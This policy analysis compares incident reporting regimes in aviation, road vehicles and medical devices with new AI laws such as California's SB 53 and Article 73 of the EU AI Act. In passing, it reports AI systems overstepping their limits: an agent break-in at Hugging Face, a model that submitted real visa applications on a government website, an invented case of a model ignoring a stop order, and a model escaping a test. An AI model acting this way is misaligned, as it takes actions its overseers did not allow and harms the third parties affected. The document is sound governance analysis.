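Such totals are hard to interpret. NASA called the rise in 2023 a sign of "a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, though more reports could also mean more danger. ACSF, a safety group for charter operators, recorded a fall from 210 voluntary reports in January 2025 to 146 in June in its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), and listed the season, safer flying and less willingness to report as possible causes. California will have the same difficulty interpreting its first yearly summary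 of AI incidents.

Few reports lead to an alert. By the end of 2023, NASA had issued 7,436 alerts from almost 2.07 million reports, or one for every 278. Some alerts led to simple fixes, such as a larger painted cross on closed pavement at Los Angeles airport. But NASA has no power to correct hazards itself, so it depends on the organisations it alerts.

An independent count of events gives a better idea of underreporting. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Pilots probably report their own mistakes less often, because they have more reason to hide a mistake than a bird strike.

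Close calls near Washington's Reagan National Airport suggest a much lower figure. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, testimony to Congress by the NTSB's chair, gave several counts:

| Source | What it counted | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports to an airline safety programme | Close calls between helicopters and airplanes | 1.5 |
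| Ground receivers | Resolution advisories within ten nautical miles of the airport | 15 |
| Radar-based data | Helicopters on two routes within 500 feet of an airplane | 5.6 |
| The FAA's automated risk system | Helicopters and airplanes within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 390 |

Pilots filed one report for every ten resolution advisories. This ratio is not a true reporting rate, because the counts cover different periods, some advisories may not have involved helicopters, and pilots also filed reports in other systems. Many of the 390 monthly events were probably routine, since pilots there often took responsibility for avoiding aircraft they could see. But Michigan Public (2025) reported that in 85 of the 15,214 events over 39 months, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. That is about two a month, still more than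 pilots reported to the airline programme.

### The warning that the FAA missed

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Controllers had identified the danger years earlier. After a near miss in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving or removing the helicopter route, but members recalled getting no explanation of why the FAA didn't adopt the idea. The group also proposed marking collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, which the FAA rejected because it used that term only for movements on the ground.

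The FAA also had the data. Its automated system generated 874 reports of possible risks around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. An FAA manager acknowledged that reviewers could differ over how likely a collision had been. According to the Washington Examiner news report *NTSB*, NTSB staff said the FAA mostly reviewed events one at a time to see whether somebody had broken a rule. That method can't detect a route that is dangerous even when everyone follows the rules.

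Fixed criteria had therefore identified the events, but the people who judged them missed the warning. The NTSB recommended replacing some of that judgment with an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of every event that meets it.

The information also didn't reach people who could have used it. Helicopter operators mostly didn't know that their aircraft had triggered resolution advisories in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. The Army brigade's safety manager had received no reports of near midair collisions. Congress's audit office had urged the FAA in 2021 to set up a way to exchange information with operators in the area, but the airport still had no formal process.

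The evidence on whether staff felt free to report is mixed. Some told investigators they feared retaliation, and a safety specialist who would speak only after retiring described mandatory reports that nobody filed. NTSB staff said managers often discouraged reporting because it made the facility look bad. But the tower's controllers said they were comfortable using their own protected voluntary programme, which received about 40 reports a year about the airport between 2011 and 2023.

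The FAA both regulates aviation and runs the control towers, so reports from a tower can embarrass the agency that receives them. Wei and Heim warn that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could damage their own reputation. They consider agencies without regulatory powers less exposed to this pressure.

NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) concluded that the FAA had not analysed the available data sufficiently or acted in time. More reports might have helped, but several systems already contained enough data to show the danger.

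### Which part of the design works

The fixed lists probably help people recognise a reportable event, but mandatory reports still went unfiled in Washington, which shows that a clear duty isn't enough if managers discourage reporting. The automated systems are the strongest evidence for fixed criteria because they recorded events whether or not anyone wanted to report them.

There is little sign that the length of the deadline mattered. The danger near Washington persisted for more than a decade, so it made no difference whether a pilot reported a close call after three days or ten. Speed did matter for identifying the other aircraft, which could be hard by the time the airline reviewed a resolution advisory, often several months after it happened. The NTSB therefore recommended notifying everyone involved while the data were still available.

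Protection from punishment probably encourages people to report. That would explain why controllers filed voluntary reports at an airport where other staff feared retaliation. But the penalty waiver can't explain the growth in reports to NASA from 2014 to 2023, because the waiver applied throughout that period. Some of the growth may have come from easier electronic filing or from companies forwarding copies of their internal reports.

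An independent recipient isn't enough either. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for US railways, modelled on the aviation one, but Wei and Heim note that only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. The railway system depends on companies agreeing to join, whereas a pilot can write to NASA whether or not the airline takes part.

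NASA's aviation reporting system was voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent from the start, so researchers can't tell from its history how much each feature contributes. They would need a case where only one feature changed, such as a group of workers gaining the penalty waiver, and would have to measure reports per flight to account for changes in traffic.

### Whether the model suits AI

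Shrishak, and Croxton and colleagues, are among those who recommend the FAA's voluntary programmes as a model for AI, according to Wei and Heim. The main argument for voluntary reporting is that severe harm is rare, so most lessons come from near misses. One estimate from healthcare is that up to 300 near misses occur for every harmful event. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that mature high-risk industries systematically record near misses and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

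Wei and Heim themselves doubt that aviation's approach would transfer to AI. AI developers compete closely and have been reluctant to share even basic information about their models. The FAA runs some of its programmes together with labour unions, which hardly exist in AI. General-purpose AI can also cause harm in many industries, so many more organisations would have to take part. And a regulator that works closely with a handful of powerful companies may end up serving their interests.

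The penalty waiver would be particularly hard to copy. It is valuable to pilots because they need a licence to work and want to avoid a suspension, but AI engineers have no licence to lose, and the fines in the AI laws fall on companies. Engineers have more to fear from their employers, so the EU's ban on employer retaliation is a more useful precedent.

Removing names would also protect people less in AI than in aviation. NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, so a report without a name could have come from thousands of people. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a report describing how a model escaped a particular kind of test could identify the developer, and perhaps the team, even without names. The recipient could leave out the technical details, but other developers need them to learn from the failure.

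Aviation also has millions of broadly similar flights, so analysts can calculate how often something goes wrong and compare the rates across airports or years. AI models and the ways people use them change quickly, which makes such rates harder to interpret.

Automatic counting looks more promising. Developers already log much of what their agents do. They could use those logs to count defined events, such as an agent connecting to an outside system without permission, whether or not an employee reports them. Automatic counts would not replace human reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

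The recommendation to notify everyone involved would be easy to apply to AI incidents, and it wouldn't depend on anonymity or a penalty waiver. A company may not know that an AI agent has entered its system, just as the helicopter operators did not know about the alarms they had caused.

An independent investigator would be harder to replace. The NTSB could examine the FAA's decisions because it is a separate agency with a legal mandate to investigate. After the Hugging Face break-in, the nearest equivalents were METR and Redwood Research, which investigated but have no legal power to demand records. Even the NTSB complained that the FAA repeatedly agreed to provide information and then failed to do so.

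## What regulators receive and can use

The FAA received plenty of information about the danger near Washington and didn't act on it. An incident report prevents harm only if the regulator's staff check that it is complete, decide how urgent it is (triage), ask the company for whatever is missing, compare it with other reports, and then act, for example by warning other companies or seeking a recall. Each step depends on what the company was required to report.

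### California's four fields

The four fields that SB 53 requires, in the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, fit into a few lines. This invented report would satisfy all of them:

- Date: 3 March 2027.
- Why it qualifies: loss of control of a frontier model, causing bodily injury.
- Description: a model that was operating laboratory equipment carried on after staff told it to stop, and a technician suffered burns.
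- Internal use: yes.

An investigator couldn't learn from this report which model was involved, whether customers use the same one, what equipment and permissions it had, or whether the model ignored the instruction or never received it. Nor could the investigator tell whether the same thing had happened before or whether the model is still running. A developer could volunteer this information but isn't required to.

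The investigator couldn't even tell whether the report was on time, because the 15 days run from the day the developer discovered the incident, and the only date the law requires in the report is the date of the incident. If this report arrived on 10 April, it could have been on time or more than three weeks late.

Sidhu and colleagues argue that to find the cause of an incident, investigators need to know how people interacted with the system, what its agents did, and whether anybody had changed the agents' tasks or permissions. Investigators also need records of the company's decisions, such as which safeguards it had documented and who approved exceptions. Much of this exists only in logs that a company may routinely delete. US aircraft operators must preserve the wreckage after an accident, but the reporting section of SB 53 doesn't require companies to preserve logs.

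That section also does not give the Office of Emergency Services the power to demand answers to follow-up questions. The office must review developers' reports, and it or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Any action would probably have to come from one of those. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and the office can compare incident reports with these summaries. For example, if a developer had assessed the risk of losing control of a model as negligible in January, a loss of control in March would deserve a closer look.

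It is unclear how many reports Cal OES has received. Its reporting portal page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, explains who can file but gives no count. When the committee chair asked Snow in August whether any reports had come in, he didn't give a number either.

The annual summary, due from January 2027, may not settle the question. The office must give the legislature and the governor "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed since the previous summary. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law doesn't require a breakdown by type of incident, the number of late reports, or an account of what the office did about them. If only two or three developers filed reports, even naming the type of incident could identify one of them, so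 a cautious office might publish very little.

California can still make some of these choices. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists how to triage incident information among the early design decisions that will shape the state's management of AI risk for years.

### Five years of crash reports

The longest national record of mandatory AI incident reports probably comes from cars. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, has required named companies to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all of the driving under at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed but need a human to watch the road.

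A crash is reportable if its result is on a list and the system was in use at any point from 30 seconds before impact until the end of the crash. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version of the order, took effect on 16 June 2025 and changed both the list and the deadlines.

| Result of the crash | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, or anybody taken to hospital for treatment | One day, with an update within ten days | Five days |
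| Pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car | One day if involved, with an update within ten days | Five days if struck |
| Airbag deployment | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Five days | Five days, for automated driving systems only |
| Any other crash of an automated driving system | Monthly | Monthly, if damage should exceed $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle hit something |
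| No crashes that month | A report confirming this | Nothing |

The five-day deadline was a compromise introduced by a 2023 amendment, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). Companies now update a five-day report only if they learn something materially new about certain fields, and they do so by the middle of the following month.

NHTSA's reasons for dropping the one-day deadline are useful evidence, because few regulators have explained publicly why a deadline was too short. The agency wrote in *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), a filing to the White House budget office, that companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet the deadline, while its own follow-up often didn't begin for several days. Companies also tended to phone immediately about the most noteworthy crashes, whatever the order required. Some commenters had argued that one-day reports were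 more likely to contain mistakes. The agency still wanted reports within five days, because evidence can disappear if it waits longer.

A short deadline makes sense only where someone is ready to use the report. A 24-hour notice of an AI incident is useful if an official will read it that day and can warn the victims. If it will sit in a queue for days, the developer's engineers could have spent the time containing the incident instead.

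The order's test for when the deadline starts is much stricter on companies than the tests in the AI laws. A company has "notice" once it receives information about an alleged crash from any source and in any form, including a lawsuit or a news story, even if it hasn't verified the information. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), which answers public comments, explains that the agency wants reports while the evidence is fresh and that waiting for verification would delay them. A company therefore can't postpone its deadline by investigating slowly. The drawback is that some first reports will be incomplete or wrong. The company has to update a report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to seek out more information.

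The same notice defends the order's "broad and objective" definition of a crash as a way to reduce the number of judgment calls companies make. Any physical impact with another road user or with property counts if it allegedly caused damage, injury or death.

These choices seem to have made reports cheap to produce. NHTSA estimates that each one takes two hours, including an hour of an engineer's time and 20 minutes of a lawyer's, and costs about $253. This gives an actual figure for the cost of applying a rule once in Kaplow's model, though it leaves out the time companies spend on crashes they decide not to report. A developer that had to judge whether a model's behaviour "materially increased" catastrophic risk would surely need more than 20 minutes of legal advice.

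NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year from about 110 companies. It estimates that three quarters of them take 15 minutes to screen and the rest take two hours on average. That comes to roughly 6,580 hours a year, or the work of about four people, and the longer reviews take up almost three quarters of it. The estimate covers deciding which crashes to investigate, but not the investigations themselves.

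### What the crash reports leave out

Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports alone. Suppose one company reports 100 crashes in a year and another reports 20. If the first company's cars drove 50 million miles and the second's drove 2 million, the first company had a lower crash rate despite reporting more crashes, with two per million miles compared to the second's ten.

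In August 2025, heise online's *US authority investigates* attributed 2,308 of the just over 2,600 driver-assistance crashes reported since 2021 to Tesla. Tesla is the largest maker of such cars on the US market, which may partly explain its large share. It could also know about more of its crashes than other companies do. NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns that some manufacturers receive crash data from the vehicle almost immediately, while others may learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them. A company with worse monitoring can therefore look safer even if it reports every crash it knows about.

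The page lists other problems:

- Several reports may describe the same crash, and NHTSA can't always match them if a field such as the vehicle's identification number is missing or wrong.
- Initial reports often contain unknown values, for instance on whether anybody was injured.
- Under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes reported a driver-assistance system as an automated driving system, or the reverse.
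- Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential, and one of these is the narrative, which is the only place for anything that the fixed fields don't cover.

Some commenters asked NHTSA to collect mileage. The agency refused because it regards the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a way to compare companies, and it can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation. That is a fair answer for an agency looking for defects, but less satisfactory for legislators who hope to learn from incident reports whether a technology is getting safer.

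Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that a rise in reports can mean that each use of a system has become riskier, that people use it more, or that they have become more likely to report incidents. Regulators can't tell which from counts alone, and they usually lack data on use. Automated vehicles in California are an exception, because the state's motor vehicle department collects both collision reports and miles driven. For deepfakes, the researchers had to estimate use from the popularity of open-source software, a much rougher measure.

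Without data on how much the models are used, readers of California's AI summary won't know whether a rise from four incidents to eight means frontier models became more dangerous or developers ran twice as many agents. A count of agent hours or test runs would help, and developers already have much of that data.

Mandatory reports are still far better than what regulators receive without a duty to report. The AI Incident Database, which relies on public submissions and news coverage, yielded 75 automated-vehicle incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, with an average delay of 170 days. NHTSA expects reports of about 5,400 crashes involving automated driving systems in one year. Most of those crashes will be minor, and traffic has grown, but the difference is too large for either to explain fully.

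NHTSA found that duplicate reports added little to its investigations and sometimes caused confusion, so since 2025 only one company has to report a crash unless another has materially different information. Wei and Heim describe a case where duplicates helped. In the FAA's data on wildlife strikes, reports from air traffic staff added details to about 7% of the records that other people had already filed. NHTSA's exception would matter a great deal for AI incidents. OpenAI and Hugging Face each knew things about the July break-in that the other didn't, so a rule that accepted only one report would have left the regulator without some of that information.

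### Cruise and Tesla

Even when an incident clearly meets the reporting threshold, the report can leave out the most important fact. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA promptly but did not mention that the car had dragged her.

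In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. Two months later, the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

The fixed threshold and one-day deadline worked as intended here because the crash was clearly reportable, but they couldn't ensure that Cruise described it honestly. The omission mattered because the dragging was the part that pointed to a defect in the car's software, which had started a manoeuvre that was dangerous with a person underneath. An official who read only Cruise's account might reasonably have blamed the other driver and not investigated further. Cruise's account could be checked against video of the crash, and California's motor vehicle department was also investigating. A developer's "short and plain statement" about a model's behaviour inside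 its own laboratory would face no such check.

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry because Tesla had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes (NHTSA, 2025). Most of these reports were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Many arrived in a single batch, and others on a rolling basis. Tesla blamed the delays on a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed.

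NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a September letter to Tesla, lists about 120 suspect reports and shows how much work it takes to prove that a report is late. For each, the agency asked when Tesla first received notice, why the report took so long, what each relevant employee did to discover the crash, and when the first employee learned of it. It also asked for a history of system outages since August 2021 and for any reportable crashes that customers had told Tesla about but Tesla hadn't reported. Some reports gave the source of Tesla's knowledge as an "Internal Data Process Review", and the agency asked what that meant.

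The answers were due on 6 November 2025, and NHTSA doesn't appear to have announced an outcome. The case may depend on whether Tesla had received a car's crash data if the data reached its servers but a fault kept anyone from seeing it. The order's definition covers information from any internal source in any form, which favours NHTSA. If the fault stopped the data from leaving the car, Tesla has a much better defence. AI laws will raise the same question, for example when a developer's monitoring tool logs a dangerous event that nobody reads. A test based on "discovering" the event would probably protect the developer.

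NHTSA could spot late reports because its form records when a crash happened and when the report arrived. A gap of several months stood out, and the fixed deadlines gave the agency a reason to ask about it. The possible penalties are also larger than in California's AI law, at up to $27,874 per violation per day and about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### A 30-day deadline in four million reports

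The Cruise and Tesla cases are too few to show how often companies miss a fixed deadline, but medical device reporting offers a much larger sample. In the US, manufacturers must generally report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning of it, or within five working days in some urgent cases.

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined the first reports that manufacturers submitted to the FDA's database between September 2019 and December 2022. According to Physician's Weekly, the sample included 13,587 deaths, about 1.55 million injuries and 2.87 million malfunctions, from 3,028 manufacturers.

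| Time from the manufacturer's notification to its report | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because of missing or invalid dates | 15.5% |

Of the reports with usable dates, about 84% were on time. Among the late ones, twice as many arrived after 180 days as between 31 and 180 days. This looks more like companies finding or releasing old cases long afterwards, as in Tesla's batch, than staff needing a little longer to finish their assessments. Delays of that second kind would put most late reports in the weeks after the deadline. Extending the deadline to 45 or 60 days would therefore probably do little to reduce late reporting.

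Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, as MedTech Dive notes, and the researchers suggested that more active enforcement by the FDA could deter lateness. Because late reports were so concentrated, a regulator with few staff could address most of the problem by dealing with three companies. The concentration also means that the 71% doesn't describe a typical manufacturer.

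The delays matter because these reports are the FDA's most common basis for starting a safety communication, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory*. Manufacturers submit more than 95% of them, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, so doctors and patients are unlikely to fill the gap. An editorial published with the study, quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025), argued that a better remedy is active surveillance, which means searching routine health records for signs of harm instead of waiting for companies to report it.

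The study has two limits as a test of fixed deadlines. It includes only events that manufacturers eventually reported, so a company that never reported anything would not appear in it. It also has no comparison group with a flexible deadline. But nobody could have done such a study under a duty to report "promptly", because there would have been no date after which a report counted as late. Even with a fixed deadline, the researchers could not tell whether almost one report in six was late, because dates were missing. In California, where the law doesn't require the date of discovery, that could be true of every report.

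### When more reports help

If the reporting threshold is lowered, a regulator learns of more of the dangerous incidents but has less time to read each report. For example, a hypothetical agency has 3,000 staff hours a year to screen AI incident reports, about the working time of two people. In the same year, 50 incidents involve a dangerous fault that the agency would want to act on.

How likely its staff are to recognise such a fault depends on how long they spend on the report. Assume that they recognise half of the faults if they spend an hour on each report, three quarters if they spend three hours, and in general a share of h/(h + 1) if they spend h hours. If H is the number of staff hours, n the number of reports and S the number of dangerous faults among them, then each report gets H/n hours and the agency recognises

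S × H / (H + n)

faults in the year. The table applies this to three thresholds, each of which includes everything in the previous one.

| Invented figures | Deaths and serious injuries | Adding unauthorised access to outside systems | Adding any unexpected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per year | 100 | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| Dangerous faults among them | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Staff time per report | 30 hours | 3 hours | 15 minutes |
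| Chance of recognising a fault | 97% | 75% | 20% |
| Faults recognised | 9.7 | 22.5 | 8 |
| Faults reported but overlooked | 0.3 | 7.5 | 32 |

Adding unauthorised access more than doubles the number of faults that the agency recognises, even though its staff have a tenth of the time for each report. Adding all unexpected behaviour brings in reports of ten more faults, but the agency recognises fewer faults in total than it did with the narrowest threshold. In addition, 32 companies can now truthfully claim that they told the government about a danger and heard nothing back.

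Lowering the threshold helps if S grows by a larger factor than H + n. Moving from the narrowest threshold to the middle one triples S and raises H + n by 29%. The next step raises S by a third but almost quadruples H + n.

Hiring more staff improves results under the widest threshold, but slowly. The agency would need 32,000 hours, more than ten times what it has, to match the middle threshold. Sorting the reports first takes far less staff time. Suppose that staff spend 1,000 hours sorting the 12,000 reports, at five minutes each, and pick out 1,000 that contain 36 of the 40 faults. They then have two hours for each selected report and recognise 24 faults, slightly more than under the middle threshold. If the form had fixed fields, such as whether the model reached an outside system or whether anyone was hurt, software could do the sorting. Staff would then have three hours for each selected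 report and would recognise 27 faults.

So the form can matter more than the threshold. But quick sorting works only for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and reviewers can miss even those, as FAA reviewers did near Washington. If sorting had kept only 20 of the 40 faults in the example, the agency would have recognised about 13, far fewer than with the middle threshold.

The model also treats every report separately, which underestimates the value of minor ones. One report of an agent ignoring an instruction may mean little, but 40 such reports from different companies in one month could reveal a fault in a tool they all use. Extra reports are most valuable when someone can search them together, which again requires companies to describe similar events in similar terms. Sidhu and colleagues found that AI incidents have no standard classification, which makes triage decisions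 hard to compare between companies or countries.

NHTSA has moved towards collecting fewer reports. After reading thousands of them, it stopped collecting reports of many minor collisions because it had found that these were less likely to lead to action, and it wanted its staff to concentrate on severe crashes. It also declined to require reports of near misses, saying they would add to companies' burden. It had less evidence for the second decision, since it had received no near-miss reports under the order from which to judge their value.

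If twenty frontier developers each filed one report a week, they would file 1,040 a year, about as many as in the middle column. The number that national authorities receive under Article 73 could be much closer to the one in the last column.

### What arrives under fixed and open criteria

Suppose two developers each have 20 incidents in a year, six of which involve unauthorised access to an outside system. Both would file six reports if the law required them to report such access. If it required them to report "serious" incidents instead, a cautious developer might file 15 and a bold one three. The regulator would then see a fivefold difference in reports between two companies with identical records, and might well investigate the cautious one because it filed more.

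The open duty may still bring in reports of kinds of failure that no drafter had imagined, which the fixed duty can't. One of the cautious developer's nine extra reports could describe such a failure, and a regulator looking for new dangers might value that report more than all the comparable ones. But the regulator can't rely on receiving it, because the other developer may have had the same failure and not reported it.

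Fixed criteria make data only partly comparable. NHTSA warns against treating its crash reports as representative, because companies differ so much in what they can detect. Changing the criteria also makes earlier and later data harder to compare. Since June 2025, companies no longer report driver-assistance crashes just because a car was towed away, so comparisons with earlier data have to account for those missing crashes. NHTSA kept the 30-second window partly because changing it could make trends harder to compare.

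The main advantage of fixed criteria is that outsiders know what the reports leave out and can look for it elsewhere. Running a red light without hitting anything is not a crash, so companies do not have to report it under the order. When NHTSA investigated whether Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software was breaking traffic laws, it relied on 62 complaints, four media reports and only 14 reports under the order. The mandatory reports alone would have made a much weaker case, but the agency knew that they covered only crashes, and it had a separate channel for drivers' complaints.

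An AI regulator would need a similar channel, and California has a partial one. Its portal accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers, but the law requires the office to review only the developers' reports.

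## Mixed designs and how they are kept up to date

Most reporting laws mix fixed rules with flexible standards. Their drafters hope the rules will produce comparable reports and the standards will cover failures nobody foresaw. Whether this works depends on how the two are combined, and on who can change them when an incident shows they don't work together.

### Ways of combining the two

The simplest mixed design is a list of events followed by a catch-all such as "or any other serious incident". Staff can apply the list without a lawyer, and the catch-all is meant to cover events the drafter didn't think of.

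An episode that Anthropic disclosed in October shows why a list of reportable incidents needs a catch-all category. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. A list limited to deaths, break-ins and stolen weights would have missed this event, and few drafters would have thought to add mistaken visa applications.

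However, courts often read a catch-all at the end of a list as covering only things similar to those on the list. If every listed event involves injury or damage, a developer can argue that "any other serious incident" must involve them too. A drafter can prevent this by stating that the catch-all also covers events unlike those on the list. The catch-all is still a standard, so the developer makes the first decision about what is serious, but the common events on the list don't depend on that decision. California's law has no catch-all, since its open-ended category covers only deception.

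The GDPR pairs a broad threshold with a short fixed deadline, so companies tend to report incidents before assessing them. This suits a regulator that wants early warnings and has the staff to read them, but it also inflates the incident count with events that turn out not to qualify. DORA reduces this problem by letting a bank reclassify a major incident as minor after further assessment. An AI law could include the same provision with very little extra work.

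Other laws set the deadline by severity, as California does with its limits of 24 hours and 15 days. A company then can't know its deadline until it knows how severe the incident is, and severity can change. Suppose a provider covered by Article 73 of the EU AI Act learns on day 0 that a patient is seriously ill and that its system may have played a part. It has at most 15 days to report, but on day 12 the patient dies. The limit for a death is ten days, so if the provider counts from day 0, its report was due two days before the death. If the death counts as a new incident, the report is due by day 22, a week later than if the patient had survived.

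Legislators are unlikely to have intended either result. The flexible part of Article 73 makes up for the flaw in the fixed part here, because the provider must report a death immediately once it suspects that its system was the cause, probably on day 12. A law without such a standard could require a report within 24 hours after the company learns that an incident has become worse, or by the original deadline if that comes first.

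Grading also gives companies a reason to choose the milder category. In California, a developer that decides a danger to life is not "imminent" gets 14 more days to report.

A safe harbour protects a company from penalties if it follows a stated procedure. An inspector can then check whether the company took the required steps instead of judging whether it behaved reasonably. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports.

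It is riskier to protect companies that follow a procedure and then decide not to report. The company in the earlier example faces a $300 million fine and reports because silence would cost it $26 million on average, compared with $20 million for reporting. If following the procedure removes the fine, the average cost of silence falls to $2 million and the company stays silent. The law could avoid this by protecting only companies that send the regulator a record of each decision not to report. The regulator would then learn of the event anyway, so the company would gain little by not reporting it.

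### The Commission's guidance on Article 73

A regulator can also make a standard more precise by publishing examples. The AI Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025 and to reassess it regularly. The Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025, almost eight weeks late, along with a reporting template. It said the draft clarified definitions, gave practical examples and explained how the duty relates to other laws.

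The Act covers incidents that lead to harm "directly or indirectly", and providers could argue about how indirect a link may be. The draft uses the example of a doctor who acts on a system's mistake to make clear that the reporting duty still applies when a human decision comes between the system and the harm. The provider of a recruitment tool could reasonably infer that the same applies when an employer relies on a biased score. The template asks every provider the same questions, which should make the reports easier to compare.

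But an example about a medical error offers little help to a provider whose system has damaged a building. The Act requires harm to property to be "serious" but sets no monetary threshold. Guidance also can't change the Act, so a disruption of critical infrastructure must still be irreversible to count. The guidance doesn't bind courts, which can read the Act differently. It is also about high-risk systems, so it leaves open what "serious" and "undue delay" mean for general-purpose models, whose developers already have to report incidents.

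The relationship between Article 73 and other laws was unsettled enough that the Commission asked the public for examples. Under Article 73, some providers that already have to file equivalent reports under another EU law need to report only infringements of fundamental-rights obligations. Someone still has to decide which laws are equivalent, and two regulators may give the same company different answers.

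The consultation closed on 7 November 2025. It is unclear whether a final version has appeared, since the Commission's consultation page has only the draft and the template. A delay would do limited harm before December 2027, because Article 73 has no high-risk systems to apply to until then. But this also means the Commission has no Article 73 reports to learn from, whereas the data authorities had reports to draw on when they wrote their GDPR guidance.

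### Who can change the threshold

Guidance can explain a threshold but can't move it. The laws differ in who can do that without a new statute.

| Law | Who can act without a new statute | What they can do | What they probably can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Department of Technology; Office of Emergency Services | Advise the legislature; accept an equivalent federal duty | Change which events count |
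| New York RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services | Make rules under the Act | Contradict the definition in the statute |
| US FRONTIER bill | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Raise the thresholds for which companies the law covers | Lower those thresholds, or redefine an incident |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | European Commission | Publish guidance | Change the definition of a serious incident |

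California considered a more flexible design. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Lawmakers later removed that power to address opponents' concerns. As the committee describes the enacted version, the Department of Technology may only advise the legislature on which companies the law should cover. Nobody has the ongoing job of reviewing which events must be reported. According to the law's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), smaller companies may pose a catastrophic risk in future and "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

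New York's regulator could issue rules explaining when a model's deception shows "materially increased" catastrophic risk. It probably couldn't drop the requirement that a loss of control injure somebody, because that is in the statute. The injury requirement is one reason the Hugging Face break-in fell outside the definition, so New York's legislature, too, might have to change the law to cover similar break-ins.

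The FRONTIER bill's power is even narrower. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* says the Under Secretary may raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds that determine which developers the law covers. It lists no power to lower them or to amend the definition of a critical safety incident. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, the Under Secretary couldn't extend the law to them. This also invites one-sided lobbying, because companies can ask to be exempted but nobody can ask for more companies to be covered.

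Regulators have a mixed record on speed, the usual argument for giving them this work. India's CERT-In narrowed its six-hour duty within weeks, and NHTSA has amended its crash-reporting order three times since 2021. But CISA has had more than four years to define the incidents that US infrastructure companies must report and still hasn't finished. California's legislature might well be quicker. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, almost a year and a half after the Hugging Face break-in, and lawmakers can act sooner in a special session or with a two-thirds vote.

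Legislators also have a better claim to set the threshold, because it determines who risks a penalty and voters can remove legislators from office. A regulator that defines reportable events will also receive the reports, so it may prefer a definition that limits its workload or spares it embarrassment. The FAA's handling of the close calls near Washington is a reason to take this risk seriously.

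Frequent changes to the list, whoever makes them, require developers to update their monitoring tools and retrain staff. They also make this year's count harder to compare with last year's. A company might reasonably prefer a strict list that stays the same for two years to a lenient one that changes every few months.

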